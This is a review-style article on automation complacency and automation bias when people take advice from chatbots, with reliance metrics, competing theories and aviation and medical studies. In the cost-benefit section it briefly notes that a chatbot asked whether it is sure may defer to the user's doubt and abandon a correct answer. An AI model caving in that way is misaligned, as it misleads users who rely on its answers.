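# Automation complacency in everyday AI advice: how users' attitudes, their circumstances and the system's features combine

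## What automation complacency is and how it is measured

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes call for. The term comes from aviation, where investigators applied it to crews who assumed a system was working and stopped looking at it. People now ask chatbots about their health, money, work and relationships, and the same lapse can occur when someone acts on an answer without checking whether it is right.

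In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to each read a description of a medical problem and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Two participants sent almost the same message describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that causes a sudden, severe headache and needs emergency treatment. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The chatbots date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but someone who sees only one reply still cannot tell that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

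Whether a user checks the AI's advice depends partly on disposition, which covers the user's attitudes to AI, readiness to trust, knowledge, self-confidence and enjoyment of effortful thought. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld some information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

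Users' circumstances also matter, because they affect how much time, money and effort it takes to check a piece of advice. A user with a nurse in the family can check with a phone call, while a user who is alone at midnight and cannot afford a doctor will find it much harder. The system's features matter too, such as its accuracy, how confidently it words its answers and whether it gives sources. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which tested a chatbot on written descriptions of symptoms, found that the chatbot repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action when the symptoms called for it. Fluent wording can make such failures easy for users to miss.

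These causes may have what statisticians call an interaction effect, in which the effect of one factor changes with the level of another. For example, confident wording may sway a user who takes confidence as a sign of knowledge but not a more suspicious user. The threefold division goes back to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which traced complacency to the interplay of "personal, situational, and automation-related characteristics". That literature was mostly about operators at work, and its main situational variables were workload, time pressure and accountability. Income, schooling and the price of a doctor's appointment become relevant when the user is at home.

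### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of error

Parasuraman and Manzey defined complacency as poorer detection of malfunctions under automation than under manual control. This definition works in a simulator, where an experimenter can run the same task with and without automation. But when someone asks an AI about a headache, there is no manual version of the task for comparison, so a broader standard based on the error rate and the stakes suits everyday advice better. By that standard, it is often reasonable to leave advice unchecked. A chatbot that gets one answer in fifty wrong needs little checking when it recommends films, but a good deal when it recommends drug doses. A user can also be complacent without coming to harm, if the unchecked answer happens to be right.

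Automation bias occurs when people make an error because they rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information themselves. In a commission error, the user follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when someone takes two medicines together because a chatbot said they could, although the leaflet in the box warns against it. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, someone might ask only about the dose, get a reply that doesn't mention that the medicines interact, and never open the leaflet.

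Both definitions require that contrary evidence was available. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) define "available" information as information that a person with the expertise their role requires could recognise as contradicting the system. If workload or poor design makes that information unreasonably hard to reach, it does not count as available, and the error is not automation bias. They are writing about professional operators, but the point also applies to private users. Two people may follow the same wrong advice, one with a leaflet in hand that contradicts it and the other able to learn the truth only from a doctor they cannot afford. On this account, only the first shows automation bias, while the second person's error is due to their circumstances.

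Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of the same phenomena, and that attention is central to both. In practice, complacency describes how much a person checks, while automation bias describes a decision that went wrong.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias that lead people to follow a wrong cue. In weak automation bias, which they regard as a kind of negligence close to complacency, the user never consults the evidence that contradicts the system. In strong automation bias, the user has seen that evidence, and may have reached a correct judgement from it, but follows the system anyway. They regard this as deference, because the user treats the system's output as more authoritative than their own judgement.

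Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice. The students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

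A study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) illustrates the strong form. It asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a contradictory one from the AI. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and overturned a correct evaluation in 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

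A sceptic can object that the 38 reversals were sensible. An expert who is unsure of an estimate and has seen the system do well before has good reason to defer to it, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for the experts' confidence, so their data cannot rule this out. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust is a mismatch between a user's trust and the system's actual performance, and that self-confidence may cause this mismatch but does not determine whether it exists. They give the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant is creditworthy. The applicant has irregular income from gig work, and the officer knows that the scoring system learned from data with few gig workers in it. He still defers to the system's high-risk label because it has generally served him well.

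The loan officer is the better argument because he had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case and set it aside, which makes his choice look biased. Even a sensible policy of deferring to a system that is right more often than oneself will produce some bad reversals, and the same willingness to defer produced the 29 improvements in the pathology experiment. An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, comes closer to the loan officer's situation. Players in a trust game first judged whether a stranger would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% went on to cooperate when they received no advice, against 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. So people do override their own firm judgements on AI advice, although the experiment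 doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary life. The distinction also matters for remedies, because reminding people to look at the evidence does little for those who have already looked.

### Trust, reliance and algorithm aversion

Trust is the attitude of expecting a system to serve one well when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on its advice. The two often go together, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that people may rely on a system they do not much trust because they have to. Conversely, a user may report high trust in a system that mostly agrees with them, but this does not show whether the user could spot a wrong answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people rely on AI to save time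 or reduce their workload. A survey that finds high trust in chatbots therefore does not establish over-reliance, which means following wrong advice.

People can also reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm, which is called algorithm aversion. It often begins after the user has seen the algorithm make a mistake, and it can persist even when the algorithm clearly outperforms human judgement. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A user who becomes suspicious of everything a chatbot produces avoids over-reliance but also loses the good advice.

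### How researchers score reliance

Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and each follows 90 of them.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Share of all advice followed | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong advice followed) | 50% | 90% |
| Under-reliance (share of right advice rejected) | 0% | 10% |

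The share of all advice followed, or agreement fraction, is the same for Ana and Ben, but their over-reliance rates differ. Ben follows nine in ten pieces of advice whether they are right or wrong, so his choices show no ability to distinguish good advice from bad. If every question has two possible answers, Ana gets 90 right and Ben gets 74. Ben would have done better to copy the system every time.

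The over-reliance rate doesn't show whether Ana held some of those ten wrong opinions before she saw the advice. Most experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. This lets them compute the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer. They can also split these disagreements by who was right. Suppose that in the 20 cases of wrong advice, Ana began with the right answer 14 times, kept it ten times and gave it up four times, and that in the other six she already shared the system's mistake. Her relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers that she keeps despite wrong advice, is then 10 out of 14, or 71%. A companion measure, relative AI reliance, is the share of wrong first answers that the user changes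 to the system's answer when the advice is right.

On this stricter view, only four of Ana's ten errors count as over-reliance, because the advice changed her mind only in those four. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term in this sense. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten scored reliance by whether people followed wrong advice and rejected right advice, ten took account of the first answer in the way just described, and two used a third scheme. Over-reliance figures from different experiments may therefore not be comparable. The two-step procedure, which 20 of the 22 studies used, also has a drawback, because it makes people think before the advice arrives, which chatbot users don't have to do.

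Numerical estimates call for a different measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A car owner expects a repair to cost £100, a chatbot estimates £140, and the owner settles on £130. The weight of advice is (130 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100) = 0.75, so the owner has moved three quarters of the way to the chatbot's figure. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the user adopted it outright. The formula doesn't measure whether moving was wise. If the fair price is £100, the advice has left the owner's estimate £30 too high, but if it is £140, the owner should have moved further.

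All these scores measure outcomes. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) observes that most research on over-reliance on chatbots does the same, and that work on what users do during the interaction remains scattered. This is a serious gap for studying complacency, because someone who receives 100 right answers and checks none of them shows no measurable over-reliance, yet may follow the first wrong one. To detect complacency itself, researchers have to observe whether users check the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether people open the sources and ask follow-up questions, and planting errors to see who tries to verify them.

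### Why everyday advice is harder to study

A pilot or a radiologist has training, a defined task and, usually, an answer that someone can later confirm. A person asking a chatbot about a headache, a debt or a marriage has no training in using it and defines the task as they go along. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the usual measures fail here partly because a conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects the advice. An early reply may also shape how the user sees the whole problem. A reply may be partly right, and the user may adopt only some of it. Many personal questions have no known right answer, so the over-reliance rate has no denominator.

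A chatbot also covers many subjects, from tax to rashes to grief, in the same fluent prose, whereas a cockpit crew can learn how well an alarm does its one job. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people struggle to predict from a chatbot's successes in one field where it will fail in another. They propose judging reliance by its results, days or weeks later if necessary, so that a user who relied on the system and did not reach the desired outcome would count as having over-relied. This measure doesn't require a known right answer, but luck can distort it. Someone who follows sound advice about a job interview and is still turned down would count as having over-relied, even though they had not.

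Most existing evidence therefore comes from better-defined tasks than the ones people bring to chatbots. This is also true of the main international assessment of AI risks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. The report treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy and cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Effort and attitude are plausible causes of complacency at home too, though the participants were labelling data and had no decision of their own at stake.

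For everyday use, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which writing with a chatbot moved people's opinions toward those the chatbot suggested. This is evidence of influence, but weaker evidence of automation bias, because an opinion can shift without anyone ignoring a fact. Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

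## Theories of why people stop checking

Both effort and attitude affected how many of the AI's errors people corrected in the annotation experiment, and researchers disagree about which kind of cause matters most. Some attribute missed checks to divided attention, some to a tendency to save mental effort, and others to too much trust. A recent theory treats AI as a third system of thought that can replace a person's own thinking. It also helps to consider whether a check would have been worth the time and effort.

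### Competing demands on attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. A pilot who steers by hand while an automated system monitors the engine gauges will tend to focus on steering, because neglecting it has immediate effects. The pilot then checks the gauges less often and can miss a fault that the system also misses.

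On this account, complacency should grow as a person's other tasks become more demanding and shrink when they have only one thing to do. Inexperience should not be the main cause, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias, which they attribute partly to similar lapses of attention, also resisted training and instructions and affected teams as well as individuals.

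These lapses may develop through ordinary learning. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer simulation built from simple linked units that learn by repetition. The simulation reproduces the basic decline in monitoring, as well as the effects of task complexity, varying reliability and handing control back to the operator from time to time. Because it doesn't model attitudes towards the system, its success suggests that complacency doesn't require an attitude of trust, though it doesn't show that people learn in the same way.

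The attention account fits a parent who asks a chatbot about a child's rash while cooking dinner, but it fits less well when someone sits alone with a phone and a single question. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading a heart trace or looking for cancer on a scan. The problem can therefore occur without competing tasks, though they may make it worse.

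A rival theory of attention could explain these cases. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when the workload is low, so someone with an easy task would have less attention available even with nothing else to do. If the two theories are combined, both heavy and light workloads would reduce checking. Almost any result would then fit, unless researchers specify in advance the workload at which people check best.

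### Saving mental effort

Studies of pilots led Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues to a different explanation. They propose that people use the automated cue as a mental shortcut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

One explanation is that people are "cognitive misers" who avoid mental effort when they can. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and colleagues (2000) attributed automation bias to limits on how people process information, rather than to a belief that computers have special authority. If this explanation is right, people should make more errors when checking takes more work, and those who make these errors should have looked up less information. Experimenters can test the second prediction by recording what people open and read.

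A chatbot makes this shortcut unusually attractive because it can give a finished answer in seconds. Someone with a question about a pension might otherwise have to read several official pages and work out which rules apply. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey report that bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis. For example, a reply that recommends a particular tablet for a headache leaves the user much less to think through than one that lists possible causes.

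In a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, belief in the superior decision-making of computers had a relatively weak correlation with commission errors. In their earlier work, the same kind of belief strongly predicted whether people followed a computer's recommendation against contradictory information. All the relevant data had been easy to reach in the earlier work, and Skitka and colleagues concluded that vigilance and effort matter more when information is harder to obtain. If they are right, trust would matter most when the contradictory evidence is already on the screen, and effort would matter most when the user has to look for it.

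Jovchevski and colleagues relate the mental-economy account to a philosophical view that biases are ways of managing uncertainty, are not objectionable in themselves and may be indispensable. On another view, a bias is a systematic departure from some standard of correctness, and a mental shortcut is not necessarily a bias.

Mental economy, the idea that people stop checking to save effort, does not easily explain strong automation bias. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, some pathologists gave up a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one after they had already done the work of making their own.

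### Too much trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, start from the user's expectations and treat trust as one step towards reliance. A person's information and experience produce beliefs about a system, the beliefs shape trust, trust leads to an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to actual reliance if the situation allows. Nobody can fully understand a complex system or watch everything it does, so trust is useful as a substitute for supervision when direct observation is impractical.

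Trust becomes overtrust when it exceeds the system's capabilities. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Lee and See distinguish several ways in which trust can fail to match a system. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the system's capability, and resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 98% of questions about film dates but only 70% of questions about welfare benefits, and a user expects it to be right about 90% of the time on films and 88% on benefits. The user's trust has poor resolution, because it differs by only two percentage points between the subjects while accuracy differs by 28. It is also poorly calibrated, since it is too low for films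 and too high for benefits. Lee and See also describe specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to particular parts or functions of a system. A user whose trust has low specificity applies one general opinion of the chatbot to every subject.

People come to trust a system partly by reasoning about its performance, but also by analogy and through feelings. Lee and See cite research in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while more tentative wording tended to appeal to submissive ones. The same feature, such as confident wording, can therefore affect trust differently depending on the user's disposition.

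The overtrust account predicts that people check less as their trust rises above the system's real accuracy, and that giving them accurate information about its errors makes them check more. Lee and See add that workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort involved affect reliance.

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review *Trust in Automation* divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general. Situational trust depends on the setting and on the person's state at the time, including workload and mood. Learned trust comes from experience with a system and from what the person has heard about it. Someone who generally likes new technology may trust a chatbot more when tired and worried at midnight, and more still if it helped with a tax form last month.

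These layers partly match the division into dispositions, circumstances and system features, since users learn about a system from its behaviour. The match is incomplete because circumstances can affect checking without affecting trust. For example, a pay cut may leave a user unable to afford a solicitor to check the chatbot's advice, without changing their opinion of the chatbot.

Learned trust can also go wrong because people who rarely check notice only the mistakes that have visible consequences, so the chatbot's record looks better than it is. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, propose that trust leads to routine use, which with repetition becomes a habit of quickly handing problems to the AI. In their survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities, those who trusted and routinely used AI reported less reflection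 and critical thinking in their coursework. The survey doesn't establish which came first, and students who already disliked effortful thinking may have turned to AI more often.

### AI as a third system of thought

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that this account is incomplete because it places all thinking inside the brain. Their Tri-System Theory adds System 3, the "artificial cognition" that AI systems perform outside the brain. System 3 is automated, draws on data and responds to the user as the exchange proceeds.

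The theory describes several routes from a problem to a response. In the examples below, someone with spare money must choose between paying off a credit card and building up savings.

| Route | How the person decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 supplies an answer | Pays the card because debt feels bad |
| Deliberation | Conflict or doubt brings in System 2 | Compares the two interest rates |
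| Cognitive offloading | The AI assists, and the person keeps reasoning | Asks a chatbot to calculate the interest, then weighs the result |
| Cognitive surrender | After little or no thought, the person adopts the AI's answer | Has a vague preference, asks the chatbot and accepts its choice |
| Autopilot | The AI's answer goes straight into action | Passes on the question and does whatever the chatbot recommends |
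| Mixed routes | The person moves back and forth between the systems | Asks the chatbot, checks its figures with the bank and then follows it |

The theory's central idea is cognitive surrender, which Shaw and Nave define as a tendency to defer judgement, effort and responsibility to the AI, especially when its output is fluent, confident or easy to obtain. Offloading is a deliberate decision to delegate part of a task, whereas a person who surrenders stops evaluating the answer and may come to regard the AI's reasoning as their own. Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias, which refers to particular errors; a person can surrender to an AI and still get the right answer.

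Shaw and Nave expect surrender to be more likely under time pressure, on complex tasks, and among people who know little about the subject, trust AI or want to avoid effort. People who surrender should rarely override the AI, give shorter justifications and feel confident even when wrong. Their accuracy should rise when the AI is right and fall when it is wrong, a prediction Shaw and Nave tested in experiments with reasoning puzzles. They also expect rewards and feedback to weaken surrender by encouraging people to deliberate. An AI answer that is surprising or hard to process can have the same effect.

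A third system may not be necessary. Choudhuri and colleagues explain similar behaviour with the original two, by treating the handing of a problem to AI as a new System 1 habit. Their version is simpler and still allows the AI to influence what people conclude. Shaw and Nave also describe an autopilot route in which the problem never enters the brain. That is hard to take literally for a chatbot, because the user must at least recognise the problem and put it into words.

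Tri-System Theory is more useful for distinguishing offloading from surrender, which a simple over-reliance score cannot do. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender "is not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system with better judgement may be the best available policy. Surrender is therefore complacency only when the person checked less than the AI's error rate and the stakes warranted.

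### When a check is worth its cost

The cost-benefit account treats a check as something the user buys with time, money or effort. The check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability the user assigns to the advice being wrong, d is the probability that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c is the verification cost. The calculation assumes that finding the error avoids the whole loss.

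Suppose a chatbot gives advice about a dispute with a landlord. Wrong advice would cost the user £200, and a check would catch an error nine times out of ten. If the chatbot is wrong on 10% of such questions, a check is worth 0.10 × 0.9 × £200 = £18. A trusting user who believes the error rate is only 2% values the same check at 0.02 × 0.9 × £200 = £3.60. If the check costs £10, this user skips it, and the mistaken belief costs them an average of £8 per decision.

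A second user knows the error rate is 10% but would have to give up several hours' pay to see an adviser. The check costs this user £30 and is still worth only £18, so skipping it is the right decision given the user's circumstances. Only the first user is miscalibrated, but both leave the advice unchecked and face the same average loss of £20 from wrong answers. An observer who recorded only whether they checked could not tell them apart.

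The two users would need different kinds of help. Accurate information about the chatbot's errors would lead the first user to check, but the second already knows it and would need something like a free advice line. A third user might believe the error rate is 2%, which makes a check worth £3.60 to them, and also face a price of £30. Correcting the belief would raise the check's value to £18, which is still below the price. Cutting the price to £10 without correcting the belief would still leave it above £3.60. This user would check only if both changes were made, which is an interaction effect.

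Dispositions, circumstances and system features can each change several terms of the formula. The table lists effects that the formula predicts, but not their size.

| Term | Disposition | Circumstances | System features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of error (p) | General trust in AI lowers it, and AI literacy can correct it | Other people's experiences with the system can raise or lower it | Confident wording may lower it, while visible mistakes raise it |
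| Chance of finding the error (d) | Knowledge of the subject raises it | Access to a good adviser raises it | Relevant sources that the user can open raise it |
| Loss from wrong advice (L) | Dislike of risk makes the same loss count for more | Lack of savings makes the same bill more damaging | Advice to take an irreversible step raises it |
| Verification cost (c) | Enjoyment of effortful thought lowers it | Shortage of time or money raises it | Direct links to evidence lower it |

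Low income can therefore make a check both more valuable and harder to do. A £200 loss does more harm to someone with no savings, but the same person may find it harder to pay for the check or take time off. The formula alone doesn't predict whether poorer users will check more or less than richer ones.

The formula also shows why an easy check may be a poor one. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure takes almost no effort, but if this finds only one error in ten, it is worth just £2 in the landlord example. It may even do harm if the chatbot defers to the user's doubt and abandons a correct answer. The formula leaves out this risk and what a check teaches the user about later answers. A new user therefore has more reason to check than the formula suggests, because the result will help to correct their estimate of p.

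People do not normally make this calculation before acting on advice. As a description of behaviour, the cost-benefit account predicts only that checking rises and falls roughly as the formula implies. It can include much of the other theories, since overtrust lowers p and mental effort is part of c. Distraction is harder to fit in, because a distracted person may never consider checking. Strong automation bias also doesn't fit, since the user has already found contrary evidence and follows the AI anyway.

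### Whether complacency explains anything

Some researchers object to the concept of complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who argue that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. An operator can miss a signal without watching too little, because even someone who divides their attention optimally among several instruments will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. Moray and Inagaki therefore hold that researchers must first establish the optimal rate of checking, and may call operators complacent only if they check less often than that.

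Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) go further in *Human factors and folk models*, using complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that has come to look like a scientific explanation. They object that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things researchers can measure. They also say that folk models cannot be falsified and are too easily extended to situations they were never meant to cover. Saying that the Royal Majesty's crew missed the drift because they were complacent explains nothing if the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend that researchers rely less on inferred states of mind and study the characteristics of human performance instead.

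Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) reply that a large body of experiments supports the criticised concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness, which roughly means a person's grasp of what is happening around them. Researchers can measure these through behaviour, bodily responses and questionnaires, supplemented by computer models. Parasuraman and colleagues also maintain that the concepts are distinct from performance and falsifiable.

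Parasuraman and colleagues' reply is convincing for trust, because the prediction that trust leads people to miss failures can be proved wrong. A researcher can ask people how much they trust a system before it fails, then check whether those who trusted it more were more likely to miss the failure. But complacency is not one of the three concepts the reply defends. Even if trust predicts missed failures, that doesn't establish how often operators should have checked, so Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard still applies.

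*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model that calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then scores how inefficient each participant's actual monitoring was. When applied to existing data, the model showed less efficient monitoring among participants whose automation had constant, high reliability. This evidence doesn't depend on whether anyone happened to miss a fault.

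The standard still depends on the modeller's assumptions. In this model, the best monitoring strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the formula above there is less reason to check a system that makes fewer errors. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same behaviour was complacent. For everyday advice, they would also need to estimate the chatbot's error rate on the question at hand and the harm a wrong answer would do.

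### What would separate the accounts

The theories often predict the same outcome, so evidence that people followed bad advice rarely shows which one is right. Experiments can distinguish them better by changing one possible cause at a time and recording what people check. If people check more after a second task is removed, limited attention was part of the problem. If they check more when the evidence moves from a separate document to the same screen, the effort of looking was deterring them. If they check more after learning the system's true error rate, with the effort unchanged, they were trusting it too much.

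To test the cost-benefit account, an experimenter could independently vary the stakes and the effort checking takes. If the account is even roughly right, people should check more when a mistake costs £200 than when it costs £2. If they ignore both stakes and effort, habit or inattention would be a better explanation. The experimenter should also ask people how often they think the AI is wrong. Otherwise, people who skip checks because they mistakenly believe errors are rare would seem indifferent to the stakes, even though their decision is reasonable given that belief.

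The type of failure also helps to separate the explanations. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared two ways a decision aid can fail for the first time after a run of correct performance. It can give incorrect advice, which they associate with automation bias, or no advice, which they associate with complacency. Either failure should catch people unprepared if they have merely stopped paying attention to the problem. If incorrect advice does much more damage than missing advice, its content must also have misled them.

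To identify cognitive surrender, researchers need evidence about how people reached their answers. An experimenter could ask participants to explain why the advice is right, then present the same problem with one fact changed so that the advice no longer applies. Participants who used the AI to assist their own reasoning should often notice the change, while those who adopted its answer without thought should tend to repeat that answer. Poor subject knowledge could produce the same mistake, so the experimenter would first need to confirm that participants could solve such problems unaided.

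## Studies of professionals using automated aids

The concepts of complacency and automation bias come largely from aviation experiments, and researchers later applied them to medicine. Both fields suit this kind of research because an experimenter who knows the right answer can plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it.

### Pilots and flight simulators

In a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the wrong engine, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, compared with 25% who made the same error with a paper checklist. Automation therefore accounts for about 50 percentage points of the error rate. The experiment covers one emergency and doesn't measure how often pilots follow wrong advice on an ordinary flight,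 when they have more time to check other indicators.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied omission and commission errors separately, with students in place of pilots. All the students flew a simplified simulation with instruments that were always accurate, and some also had an aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The aid sometimes gave no prompt when it should have and sometimes recommended the wrong action. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students without it did, and many followed recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

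In a study of monitoring by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Those with constant reliability caught far fewer of the faults that the routine missed, which suggests that visible changes in performance give people a reason to keep looking. When watching the gauges was their only task, volunteers detected the missed faults well.

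Automation bias may also have contributed to deaths outside the simulator. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. An accident has no comparison group, so nobody can say whether operators without the system would have held their fire.

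### Prescriptions, heart traces and tissue samples

Medical experiments can test whether wrong advice is worse than none. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine fictional patients. One medicine on every list was unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of these nine prescribing errors as potentially lethal and five as serious. The prescribing software gave correct alerts for three patients and no alerts for another three. For the remaining three, it missed the unsafe medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

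The students could open a standard drug reference directly from the alert to catch the software's mistakes. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double check.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

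These rates allow a rough estimate of how accurate the alerts must be to do more good than harm. If the software is right for a proportion r of patients, and the students react to it as they did in the experiment, the alerts break even on omission errors when

8.3r + 77.8(1 − r) = 49.1

which gives r ≈ 0.41. For commission errors the equation is

5.3r + 64.3(1 − r) = 7.4

and r ≈ 0.96. The alerts would therefore reduce missed dangers even if they were wrong for more than half of the patients. But they would need to be right for about 96% of patients before they stopped causing students to leave out safe medicines, because students rarely made that mistake on their own. An aid can help with problems people usually miss and do harm on questions they would have answered correctly alone.

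The experiment probably exaggerates how often such errors happen in hospitals. The alerts were faulty for half of the patients who had them, the students had little experience of prescribing, and no real patients were at risk. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity). When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

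The errors in the pathology experiment described earlier came from a working AI system, so they were closer to what a doctor might see in practice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used 20 images and left two weeks between the experts' unaided and assisted estimates. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, but it improved the experts' performance overall. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had almost as much weight as the expert's own first estimate.

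Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. This gives some support to the sceptic's view that deferring to the AI is a sensible response to doubt. But an expert's doubt is not evidence that the AI is right about a particular image, and this AI was often wrong.

The base for the 7% rate of overturned correct judgements includes estimates in which the AI was right and others in which the expert was wrong from the start. The rate must have been higher among cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. However, no expert repeated the task without AI, and tumour-cell estimates vary a good deal, so some of the overturned judgements might have changed on a second look anyway.

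### Physicians and language models

The systems above gave an alert, a diagnosis or a number. A language model can give a physician a list of possible diagnoses with reasons for each, and the physician can decide whether to consult it. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested such voluntary use in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included practice in judging AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

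Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the faulty advice had no effect on the other three, the adjusted loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

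The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether faulty advice was worse than none. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial also doesn't show whether the course helped. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so the result depends more on how physicians react to a plausible mistake than on how often that model made one.

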